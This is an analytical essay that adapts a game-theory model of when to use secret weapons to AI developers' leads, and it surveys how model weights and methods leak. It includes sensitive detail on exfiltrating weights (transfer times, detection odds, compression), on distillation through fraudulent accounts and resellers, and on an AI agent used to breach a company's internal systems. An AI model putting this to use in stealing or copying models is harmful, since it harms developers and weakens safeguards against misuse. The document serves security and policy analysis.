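P − S is how much use lowers the secret's chance of surviving the period. If use barely lowers that chance, the difference is close to zero and the owner should use the secret even for small gains. The threshold is also low if the secret will probably expire soon anyway, because holding it back would preserve little.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then Pr(s ≥ T) is 1 − T, and G(T) is (1 + T)/2. Putting these into the equation for V gives

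T = k − √(k² − 1), where k = (1 − wS)/[w(P − S)].

With w = 0.95, S = 0.3 and P = 0.9, k is about 1.25 and the threshold is about 0.50, so the owner should let half of all occasions pass. The secret is then worth 0.87, compared with 0.70 if the owner used it every time. If P is 0.5 instead, the threshold drops to about 0.14 and waiting adds only about 2 percent to the secret's value.

An owner can also try to raise S. Firing proximity fuzes only over open water did this. In the example with P at 0.9, raising S from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the threshold to 0.31 and nearly doubles the secret's value, to 1.64. So a restriction that makes each use safer can justify using a secret more often.

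Rare but very large stakes favour waiting. Axelrod and Iliev compared stakes set by rolling an ordinary die with stakes set by a die whose faces are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Suppose the discount factor (w) and the chance that an unused resource survives to the next period (P) are both 0.9, and the chance that a used resource survives (S) is half of P. The owner should then use the resource on a roll of three or higher with the ordinary die, but wait for a 16 or 32 with the other.

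The threshold also falls when the future matters less, as it did for the fuze in the last months of the war.

### Four cases

Stuxnet was a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It gradually damaged some centrifuges by speeding them up in short bursts, while the control panel showed nothing unusual. Nobody detected it for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev describe it as a secret with good stealth but poor persistence. Its persistence was poor because it relied on four zero-day exploits, and a patch for any of them could have weakened it. Delaying Iran was also worth most before it could build a bomb, so stealth, persistence and timing all favoured using the worm early.

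The 17 months cast some doubt on the claim of poor persistence. If the worm kept working that long while in use, it would probably have lasted at least as long unused. Axelrod and Iliev also cite research suggesting that single flaws can last for years. Outsiders independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the vulnerabilities found in two popular browsers over three years. A weapon that needs four flaws at once is more fragile, but the case for early use depends more on the stakes and the stealth than on low persistence.

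The attack delayed Iran by perhaps six months. The worm's code then escaped, which set a precedent for industrial sabotage and alerted everyone who ran similar control systems. Axelrod and Iliev think the attackers may have underestimated these effects because they did not expect the code to escape.

Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had very little stealth. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Critical equipment was on isolated networks and escaped harm. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that Iran acted in haste to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet. They suggest that China used its tools for routine computer espionage because it may have expected them to become obsolete soon, or expected careless targets not to notice them.

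Axelrod and Iliev's only example of bad timing comes from trade rather than computer attacks. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which supplied 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, materials used in electronics and cars, stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. China might have kept its hold on the market for years if it had not used it, so Axelrod and Iliev argue that it should have waited for a more important dispute.

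The rare earths case is the most informative of the four because the decision could have fit the model and did not. The others are weaker tests because any early use can be explained after the fact by high stakes, high stealth or low persistence, and Axelrod and Iliev did not put numbers on these for any case. The computer scientist Eerke Boiten made this complaint on a University of Kent blog soon after the paper appeared. He thought the inputs amounted to guesses about things nobody can measure, though he found the concepts very useful.

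Even without exact numbers, the model implies that rivals with good secrets will save them for important occasions, so a quiet period is poor evidence that they have none. Axelrod suggested in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

Competition has the opposite effect on timing. When more people search for software flaws, someone else is more likely to find and report the one an attacker is saving. This lowers the flaw's persistence, so the attacker should use it sooner.

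### Adding the harm from a copy

An owner who loses a secret may lose more than its future use. The British feared that Germany would copy Window and use it to blind British radar, and the equation for V leaves out that kind of harm. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin criticise Axelrod and Iliev for leaving out losses. Their example is the diplomatic damage after Germany discovered the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. They also object that politicians tend to call every situation high-stakes, and that tomorrow's stakes usually depend on today's.

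The simplest correction is to charge the owner a cost L whenever use gives the secret away, which happens with probability 1 − S. Using the secret now yields s − (1 − S)L + wSV, and the threshold becomes

T = w(P − S)V + (1 − S)L.

With L at 0.5, half the highest possible stake, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.63 in the first example and from 0.14 to 0.41 in the second. If L is above about 1.43, the expected harm exceeds even the highest stakes, so the owner should never use the secret.

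This correction makes waiting look too safe, because the enemy might steal or reinvent the device while it sits unused. If the harm is the same however the enemy gets it, waiting also carries an expected cost of (1 − P)L. The threshold is then

T = (P − S)(wV + L).

| Chance that an unused secret survives (P) | No harm from copying | Harm of 0.5 only if use reveals the secret | Harm of 0.5 however the secret is lost |
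|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

In the top row, using the device raises the enemy's chance of getting it in that period from 10 to 70 percent. In the bottom row, the chance is already 50 percent without use, so fear of a copy barely changes the decision. The British were near the bottom-row situation with Window by late 1942, except that an unspoken truce kept both sides from using it. Representing the truce would require a model with two players, which Axelrod and Iliev left for future work.

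Paulson and Griffin built a different model, in which the owner picks a date to launch an attack, and gains and losses continue afterwards. They proved that if both stay constant or shrink steadily, the owner should launch at once or never, so waiting makes sense only if something might improve.

They also simulated gains that rose or fell at random, 10,000 times for each setting. The last available date was usually best when the steps were small, and an early date was usually best when they were large. These results are hard to use because they chose the best date already knowing how the gains had developed, which a real owner can't do. Their numbers for Stuxnet are also odd. A stealth of 0.8 and a persistence of 0.2 would mean that using the worm made it four times as likely to survive.

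### When showing a weapon is useful

Besides the direct gain from using a secret, a country may expose it so that rivals know what the country can do. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, then fails to tell anyone. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. The enemy may not believe a vague boast, but a convincing demonstration may reveal how to defeat the weapon.

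Brendan Green and Austin Long, both political scientists, propose deciding whether to use or keep a secret by asking how hard the capability would be to replace and how quickly the adversary could respond. In the early 1980s, the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so revealing the programme would have made it useless.

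The answers were different after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and the Soviet Union would have found it expensive to change its procedures and encryption. Green and Long also expected the Soviet air-defence forces, a powerful bureaucracy, to resist major changes.

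*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that revealing makes more sense in a long peacetime rivalry than scholars had assumed. Its main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. The United States hid its success in the 1960s for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. The Soviets did so after a spy ring gave the secret away, and the Americans took years to recover part of their ability to track them.

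In the model, deterrence works like a negative L. If revealing the secret by using it brings a benefit of 0.2, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The benefit is hard to estimate because, when no war happens, it is hard to tell whether deterrence prevented one or nobody was going to start one.

An owner can sometimes get the benefit of using a secret without giving all of it up. Green and Long believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by letting the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. The naval strategist James Holmes, reviewing their study in *Article Review 145* (2020), recommended the same approach of showing what a weapon can do while hiding its technical details. He added that a weapon kept completely hidden may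 perform badly in war because its users never practised with it under realistic conditions. The equation leaves out this disadvantage too, since in it a secret is equally useful whether or not anyone has practised.

Window was so simple that showing its effect nearly gave away its design. An AI developer can more easily reveal one without the other, by publishing a model's test results, or a proof the model has found, without releasing the weights or explaining its methods. Rivals still learn that the result is possible, but they get much less to copy.

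### How long does an AI lead last?

For an AI developer, the closest thing to a secret's lifetime is the time a rival takes to catch up. One public measure of this is how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counted the days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December, he put the best one, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In October the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the gap on its page *Open-weight models*, put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

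If a lead has the same chance of ending every month and lasts n months on average, its monthly persistence, P, is 1 − 1/n. P is about 0.67 for a general lead of three months and about 0.85 for a cybersecurity lead of six and a half months. With w and S still at 0.95 and 0.3, the thresholds are about 0.26 and 0.43. By these estimates, a developer should be more willing to use a general lead than a cybersecurity lead, because the general lead will disappear sooner anyway.

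Other measurements of the gap would change these thresholds. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that the gap in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a model can do. A ten-month lead would give a threshold of 0.50, the same as in the first worked example.

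A more serious problem with using these gaps to measure persistence is that the closed models in Raschka's comparison were already on sale, so rivals could study their outputs while catching up. The gaps therefore measure how long a lead lasts when the developer uses the model, which is closer to stealth. Nobody outside the companies can see how long a lead would last if the developer kept the model to itself.

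Suppose, then, that a deployed lead lasts three months, so S is 0.67. The threshold is 0.11 if keeping the model in-house would extend the lead to four months, and 0.23 if it would extend it to six. Both are below the 0.26 from the first calculation, which assumed that a deployed lead had only a 30 percent chance of surviving each month.

The gap also reflects several ways of catching up. A rival may steal weights, train on a model's outputs or do good research of its own. A model can leak through other routes too, and deployment affects some of them much more than others. Limiting deployment does little to slow a rival's own research. If that research explains most of the catching up, P and S are nearly equal and there is little reason to wait.

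Above all, a developer uses a deployed model continuously rather than saving it for one important occasion. Customers pay every month, and the stakes vary much less than in a war. Axelrod and Iliev note that when the stakes are constant, the owner should use the resource as soon and for as long as possible. A developer might still hold back if losing its lead would seriously harm it, or if the model were very valuable to its own staff.

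A rough calculation can include both. Let h be the monthly advantage the developer gets from using the model internally while its lead lasts, g the extra monthly gain from selling access, and L the harm when a rival catches up. Assume that selling access cuts the average lead from six months to three, and that w is 0.95 a month. Selling is then the better choice if

g > 0.76h + 0.04L.

L matters little because the rival catches up either way, and waiting only delays the harm by about three months. Internal use matters much more because a longer lead gives the developer's staff more months as the model's only users. If a company's strongest model is valuable mainly because it speeds up the company's own research, keeping it in-house for a while could make commercial sense even without any fear of theft.

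L deserves a small weight only if the harm would be just as great three months later. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws that a copied model would help attackers find, and a developer could strengthen its security before training a more capable model. If they did, delay would reduce the harm as well as postpone it, and the case for holding back would be stronger than the formula indicates.

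## How does a deployed AI model leak, and how does that differ from losing a weapon?

Rivals can copy a model's weights from the developer's servers or a partner's, train their own model on its outputs (distillation), or learn the developer's methods from staff and documents. Selling a model widely makes distillation much easier, but an employee can leak a method even if the company has no customers.

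For its 2024 study of model weight security, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies, and sorted 38 kinds of attack into nine categories. Most of the categories would worry any company with secrets, such as software flaws, stolen passwords, careless settings, compromised suppliers, break-ins and bribery. Only about three of the 38 attacks start from the requests customers send to a model. But wider deployment can make many of the others easier, because it usually means more copies of the weights, more suppliers and more staff.

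### Weights copied from a server

Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, but the developer needs a copy everywhere it runs the model. As demand grows, the developer adds data centres or rents space from cloud companies, which creates more copies. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways a thief can bypass the main defences.

Suppose each site independently has a 2 percent chance of theft each year. With n sites, the chance of at least one theft in a given year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2 percent for one site, 10 percent for five and 33 percent for twenty. A thief needs to succeed at only one site, because every site holds the same weights.

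Nobody knows the real chance of theft at any site, and the sites are unlikely to be independent. If all twenty run the same software, one flaw may expose them all at once, and the chance of at least one theft is lower than 33 percent. But a thief can also look for the weakest site. If one of the twenty had a 10 percent chance of theft instead of 2 percent, the chance of at least one theft would rise to 39 percent.

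The sum also leaves out theft from the developer itself, for example by a researcher who works with the weights. If the chance of such a theft were 50 percent, adding the twenty sites would raise the total risk to 67 percent, an increase of 17 points instead of 33. A developer with poor internal security therefore gains less from keeping its model off other sites.

A thief who has broken in still has to get the weights out. Transferring a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabytes a day takes 100 days, or 25 if the thief first compresses it fourfold. If the defenders have a 1 percent chance of noticing the transfer each day, the thief has a 37 percent chance of finishing unnoticed in 100 days and a 78 percent chance in 25.

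Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that the size of frontier models protects them from theft less than people thought in 2024. Moving so much data is hard to hide, but thieves could compress the weights much further than companies do when they serve customers, with little loss of quality. This could cut the time for a theft from months to days. The experiments used fairly small models, so the result for a frontier model is an extrapolation. Brown and colleagues also tested a cheap defence, hidden marks in the weights that could later prove where a stolen copy came from, though these would not stop a thief from using the copy in private.

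A developer can cap how much data leaves its servers, but the cap has to leave room for customers' answers. A customer who receives ten pages of text a day needs about 30 kilobytes, so a million customers need about 30 gigabytes a day. Pictures, speech and video take far more. A service that makes videos for millions of people needs a much looser cap than one that sends text to a few companies, and a thief can more easily hide stolen data in its traffic.

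### Copies and logins in other hands

By 2024 RAND knew of one leading AI model, and possibly a second, that had leaked and could not be recalled. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to outside researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online. A model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the weights got out through people who already had a copy, so nobody had to break into either company.

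Outsiders can also use a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. A handful of people from a private online forum gained access the same day and kept using the model regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they guessed where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems, and eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that the company had found no evidence of activity beyond those systems.

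None of these reports mentions stolen weights, and a few curious people could not have collected as many outputs as a rival company could. But limiting access to a short list of approved companies still failed on the first day. Each partner brings its own staff and contractors, so the number of partners matters less than how well the most careless one guards its logins.

### Abilities copied through outputs

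Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, depends on deployment more than any other route does, because it requires access to those answers. Companies use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it to copy Claude. By Anthropic's count, they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

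Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Delaying the release would therefore have delayed the copying of that model by about the same amount.

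In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could reach in that time, so limits on each customer's usage would not easily catch such a campaign.

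The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September, are much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
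| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Some of the data came from other people's conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers that had logged what their users asked Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, saved Claude's answers and showed them to the customers. Closing every fake account would not get back the transcripts already on sale, and wider use produces more of them.

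These counts come from a company that competes with the accused and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and outsiders cannot check them. But other accusers describe much the same thing. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and had hidden behind third-party services, according to the legal and policy site Just Security. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

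That month three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, also named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the core of these companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out more than six months before GPT-5, so at least this detail is hard to accept as written. Later versions of V3 may explain it.

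Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, defended the Chinese companies, telling the state-run Global Times that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations were meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't rebut the charge that the companies used fake accounts to get around a ban.

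It is much harder to say how much of a rival's progress came from the copying, and we can't work it out from the number of exchanges. Brown and colleagues say that models distilled from another model's answers usually perform much worse than the original. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Both can be true, since a model can improve a lot and still fall well short of the original.

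Rivals also used Claude as an ordinary research tool. Alibaba used it to help build training environments and study new model designs, and Zhipu used it to grade its models' answers and filter training data. This copies less from Claude than distillation does, but it also speeds up competitors, who couldn't do it without access to Claude.

The best evidence that limiting deployment works against distillation is that all the campaigns in the September report targeted models on general sale. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which the public could use. But it may have missed some attempts, and the distillers had good substitutes readily available.

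Those substitutes were useful to Zhipu when it sought cybersecurity skills. Its staff first tried Fable, Anthropic's best model on general sale, but gave up because safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks spoiled the results. They then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best one, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards had protected it from some copying as well as misuse, but they didn't prevent all copying. NSA, CISA and the FBI report that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

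### Methods carried by people

Methods leak mostly through people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 kinds of attack on methods, most of them carried over from an earlier list of attacks on weights and grouped into the same nine categories. The six new ones include learning a method from a former employee, drawing it out of someone in conversation and reading it over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit what former employees know, along with exposed passwords and wrong settings, because these attacks rely more on the defender's mistakes than the attacker's skill.

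In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then founded his own company. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

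In August 2026 a judge acquitted Ding of espionage because the evidence did not prove that he had colluded with the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft conviction but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that Ding is appealing. Even if the theft was feeble, he kept uploading files for most of a year without needing a customer account or a partner's data centre.

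Office systems can be easier to enter than the servers that hold weights. In October 2026, researchers from a group called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to the news-summary site AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached meeting notes, job offers and chat messages in the sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic said they did not reach source code or weights, and that it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Notes and messages written by an AI company's researchers could contain methods, so an intruder who reached those could learn something valuable without the weights.

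Wider deployment still makes a few methods easier to steal. Engineers who run a large service have to know the techniques that make it cheap to run, and a partner that runs its own copy may need the code for them. Customers can notice some methods just by using the service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Once such a model was on sale, rivals knew the idea worked, much as the world knew after August 1945 that an atomic bomb could work.

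A model kept in-house can also leak secrets to the company's own staff. For example, a coding assistant that can read most of the company's files may show an employee a method they weren't meant to see. Staff who depend on such assistants will want them to read as much as possible, which makes it harder to keep secrets compartmentalized.

### How stolen weights differ from captured weapons

A thief who has the architecture and enough chips can run stolen weights as soon as the transfer ends, without understanding how they work. The copy is exact, so nobody has to learn to make fragile parts in quantity. This removes most of the delay between capturing a device and fielding a copy, which in the military cases gave the original owner time to use the device or replace it.

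The owner may also never find out, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The US Army knew within hours that its SIGABA truck was missing from Colmar, and could change its ciphers. According to RAND, most intrusions by the stealthiest attackers, including states, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The small number of known thefts is therefore poor evidence that weights are safe. Even a developer that discovers a theft has no equivalent of changing the ciphers, because it can train a better model but can't disable the stolen one.

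A developer can let people use a model almost anywhere without sending them the weights. The gunners at Antwerp needed the proximity fuzes on site, so the Combined Chiefs had to choose between keeping the fuze secret and protecting the port. An office in Antwerp can use a model that runs in Iowa. Most customers of a hosted model therefore lose little or nothing when the developer refuses to install a copy on their premises. They lose more if their connection is unreliable or their data cannot leave the building.

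Hosting a model still exposes its outputs, much as flying H2S radar over Germany exposed its signals. Listening to those signals did not give the Germans an H2S, but a company that collects enough of a model's answers can train a similar model.

What a thief can do with stolen weights depends on how many chips the thief has. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight of the best AI chips, but one server can handle only a limited number of requests. Offering the model to millions of people, or running thousands of copies to do research, would take a large data centre. Stolen weights are therefore most valuable to a state or big company that already has such a data centre. A small criminal group could still do harm with a single server, or sell the weights to somebody with more chips. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, though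 it supports export controls and so has a reason to stress this.

Models also go out of date much faster than most weapons. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, so a model that takes 100 days to steal may be little better than a free one by the time the transfer finishes. If compression cuts the transfer to 25 days, the thief has about two months before open-weight models catch up. Closed models keep their lead in cybersecurity for longer, so a stolen model that was strong in it would also stay valuable for longer.

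Because models age quickly, a developer also has to guard each site for less time. With five sites and a 2 percent yearly chance of theft at each, the risk of a theft is about 5 percent over the six months in which a model might be worth stealing, and about 10 percent over a full year. The developer then has to protect the next model, and a thief who is still inside the network may get that one as well.

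Stolen methods can stay useful for longer than a stolen model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learns one can apply it to every model it trains until something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made their own models more useful.

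To do that, the thief would still have needed chips, data and capable engineers. A stolen method is more like the written instructions for Harry Collins's lasers than like a captured device, because much of what makes it work is tacit knowledge that moves when people change jobs. Some important methods are easier to pass on. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough that someone could have given away the idea in an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues most emphasize dividing up knowledge, so that few people know a whole method and few machines store it. A developer worried mainly about its methods would gain more from this than from turning customers away.

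## Which limits on deployment are in force for frontier models?

Developers and governments already limit where frontier models run, who may use them and how soon. They designed most of these limits to prevent misuse, such as cyberattacks by customers, and only a few mainly to prevent theft. A limit that works well against misuse can leave the model's weights just as easy to steal.

### Refusing customers by country and owner

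In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on sales in China to companies that are more than half owned by firms based there or in another country it doesn't serve, even if the companies operate elsewhere. It argued that governments could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models for military purposes or copy them through distillation to speed up their own AI development. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited turning away Chinese-controlled companies when he defended Anthropic's record.

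The ownership rule stops a Chinese firm from buying access openly through a foreign subsidiary. It does much less against a buyer who hides behind a reseller, as the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation did.

### Where the weights may go

The US government has also tried to control where developers send model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries would have had broad exemptions. The rule also included security standards for storing weights abroad. Officials were worried about both theft and misuse, fearing that an adversary with the weights could develop weapons or attack computer networks. The rule did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less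 powerful than the best open ones.

The licence requirement never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would replace it. The rule was the only control that applied to weights based on how much computation was used to train them. Older export controls remained, but they depend mainly on who receives a technology and how they will use it. For example, a company still could not knowingly help a foreign weapons programme.

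Nine days later, OpenAI and its partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. Serving customers from there means keeping a copy of the weights on site. The Commerce Department had said that American companies would operate the data centres covered by its agreement with the Emirates. This resembles the US Army's rule that SIGABA cipher machines on foreign soil needed American guards, since both arrangements allow the secret to be kept abroad but are meant to control who handles it there.

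Classified government networks have no connection to the public internet, so they would be harder for a foreign thief to reach than an ordinary data centre. In 2025 Google offered its Gemini models on a disconnected version of its cloud that the US government had authorised for secret and top secret work. The same year, Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. These models refused fewer requests involving classified material than Anthropic's public models.

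The network's isolation mainly protects the government's secrets and also helps protect the weights. But isolation makes it harder for the developer to watch for misuse or theft, because the developer's security staff can't freely connect to the network. The developer has to rely on the agency's guards and on the people the agency has cleared.

### One model under two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Anthropic says it split the release because of the risk of misuse (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, which the company says allow it to offer the model to everyone. Anthropic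 charges the same price for Mythos, the less restricted version, as for Fable.

Anthropic had introduced the arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a request to Fable 5 touched on certain topics, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and some of the redirected requests were harmless. Anthropic chose to block too much rather than too little so it could release the model quickly. It lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5 and released that model first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, which it runs in collaboration with the US government.

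The US Army protected SIGABA differently. Battalions had another machine, the M-209, and an enemy who captured one learned nothing about SIGABA's rotors. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so a thief who copied them from a server serving Fable's customers would also have Mythos. The thief could leave out the step that passes sensitive requests to a weaker model. Offering Fable to everyone probably makes Mythos easier to steal, because more customers usually means more copies of the weights.

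The safeguards may offer more protection against distillation. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, legost.in's independent guide to the June release, lists distillation among the topics that could send a request to Opus 4.8. A rival whose requests triggered the switch would collect answers from a weaker model. According to the guide, Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days for safety purposes. Investigators could use such records to connect accounts that belong to the same distiller. But the records also contain the model's answers, which a distiller would want, so Anthropic has to guard them too.

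OpenAI restricts some of its strongest capabilities in a similar way. It offers Daybreak, for cyber defence, and Rosalind, for the life sciences, only to professionals and researchers who have passed its checks. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI counts both programmes among its ways of keeping these capabilities from attackers, so their stated purpose is to prevent misuse. Google has run a smaller programme of this kind. In April 2025 it offered an experimental cybersecurity model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations for research.

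The need for such programmes has grown with the models' abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Its policy requires stronger safeguards at this level. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards on OpenAI's servers, so theft becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable.

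### Holding a model back for a time

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few organisations in April 2026 because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts the time between the two releases at less than three months. Amodei has said the company held Mythos back for four months, presumably counting from before the April announcement.

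The Combined Chiefs released the proximity fuze for use over land once an enemy copy had become less of a threat, but Anthropic ended its restriction when it thought its safeguards were ready. The length of the delay therefore depended on progress against misuse, and the weights could have been just as easy to steal in June as in April.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced another delay, with theft as one of the stated reasons. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused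 For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic is replacing software components from outside suppliers with its own code to make the weights harder to steal, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (2026). This could prevent attacks through a compromised supplier, but new code can have flaws of its own, and fewer outsiders will have tested it. Deutscher also reports that OpenAI has taken a step similar to Anthropic's delay with its next flagship model.

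Postponing training protects against theft in a way that restricting customers cannot, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. The benefit depends on how much the company improves its security in the meantime, which outsiders can't easily judge. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

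Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought the case for guarding weights was getting stronger because American companies were making distillation harder. If he is right, a rival who can no longer train on a model's answers has more reason to steal the model itself.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model from his AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both assessments could be right, because they measure different things. A company could lose weeks of sales from a new model while its researchers kept making most of their usual progress.

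Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. The pause could also delay distillation, since Anthropic had seen distillers target only generally released models, but it does little to protect weights that already exist.

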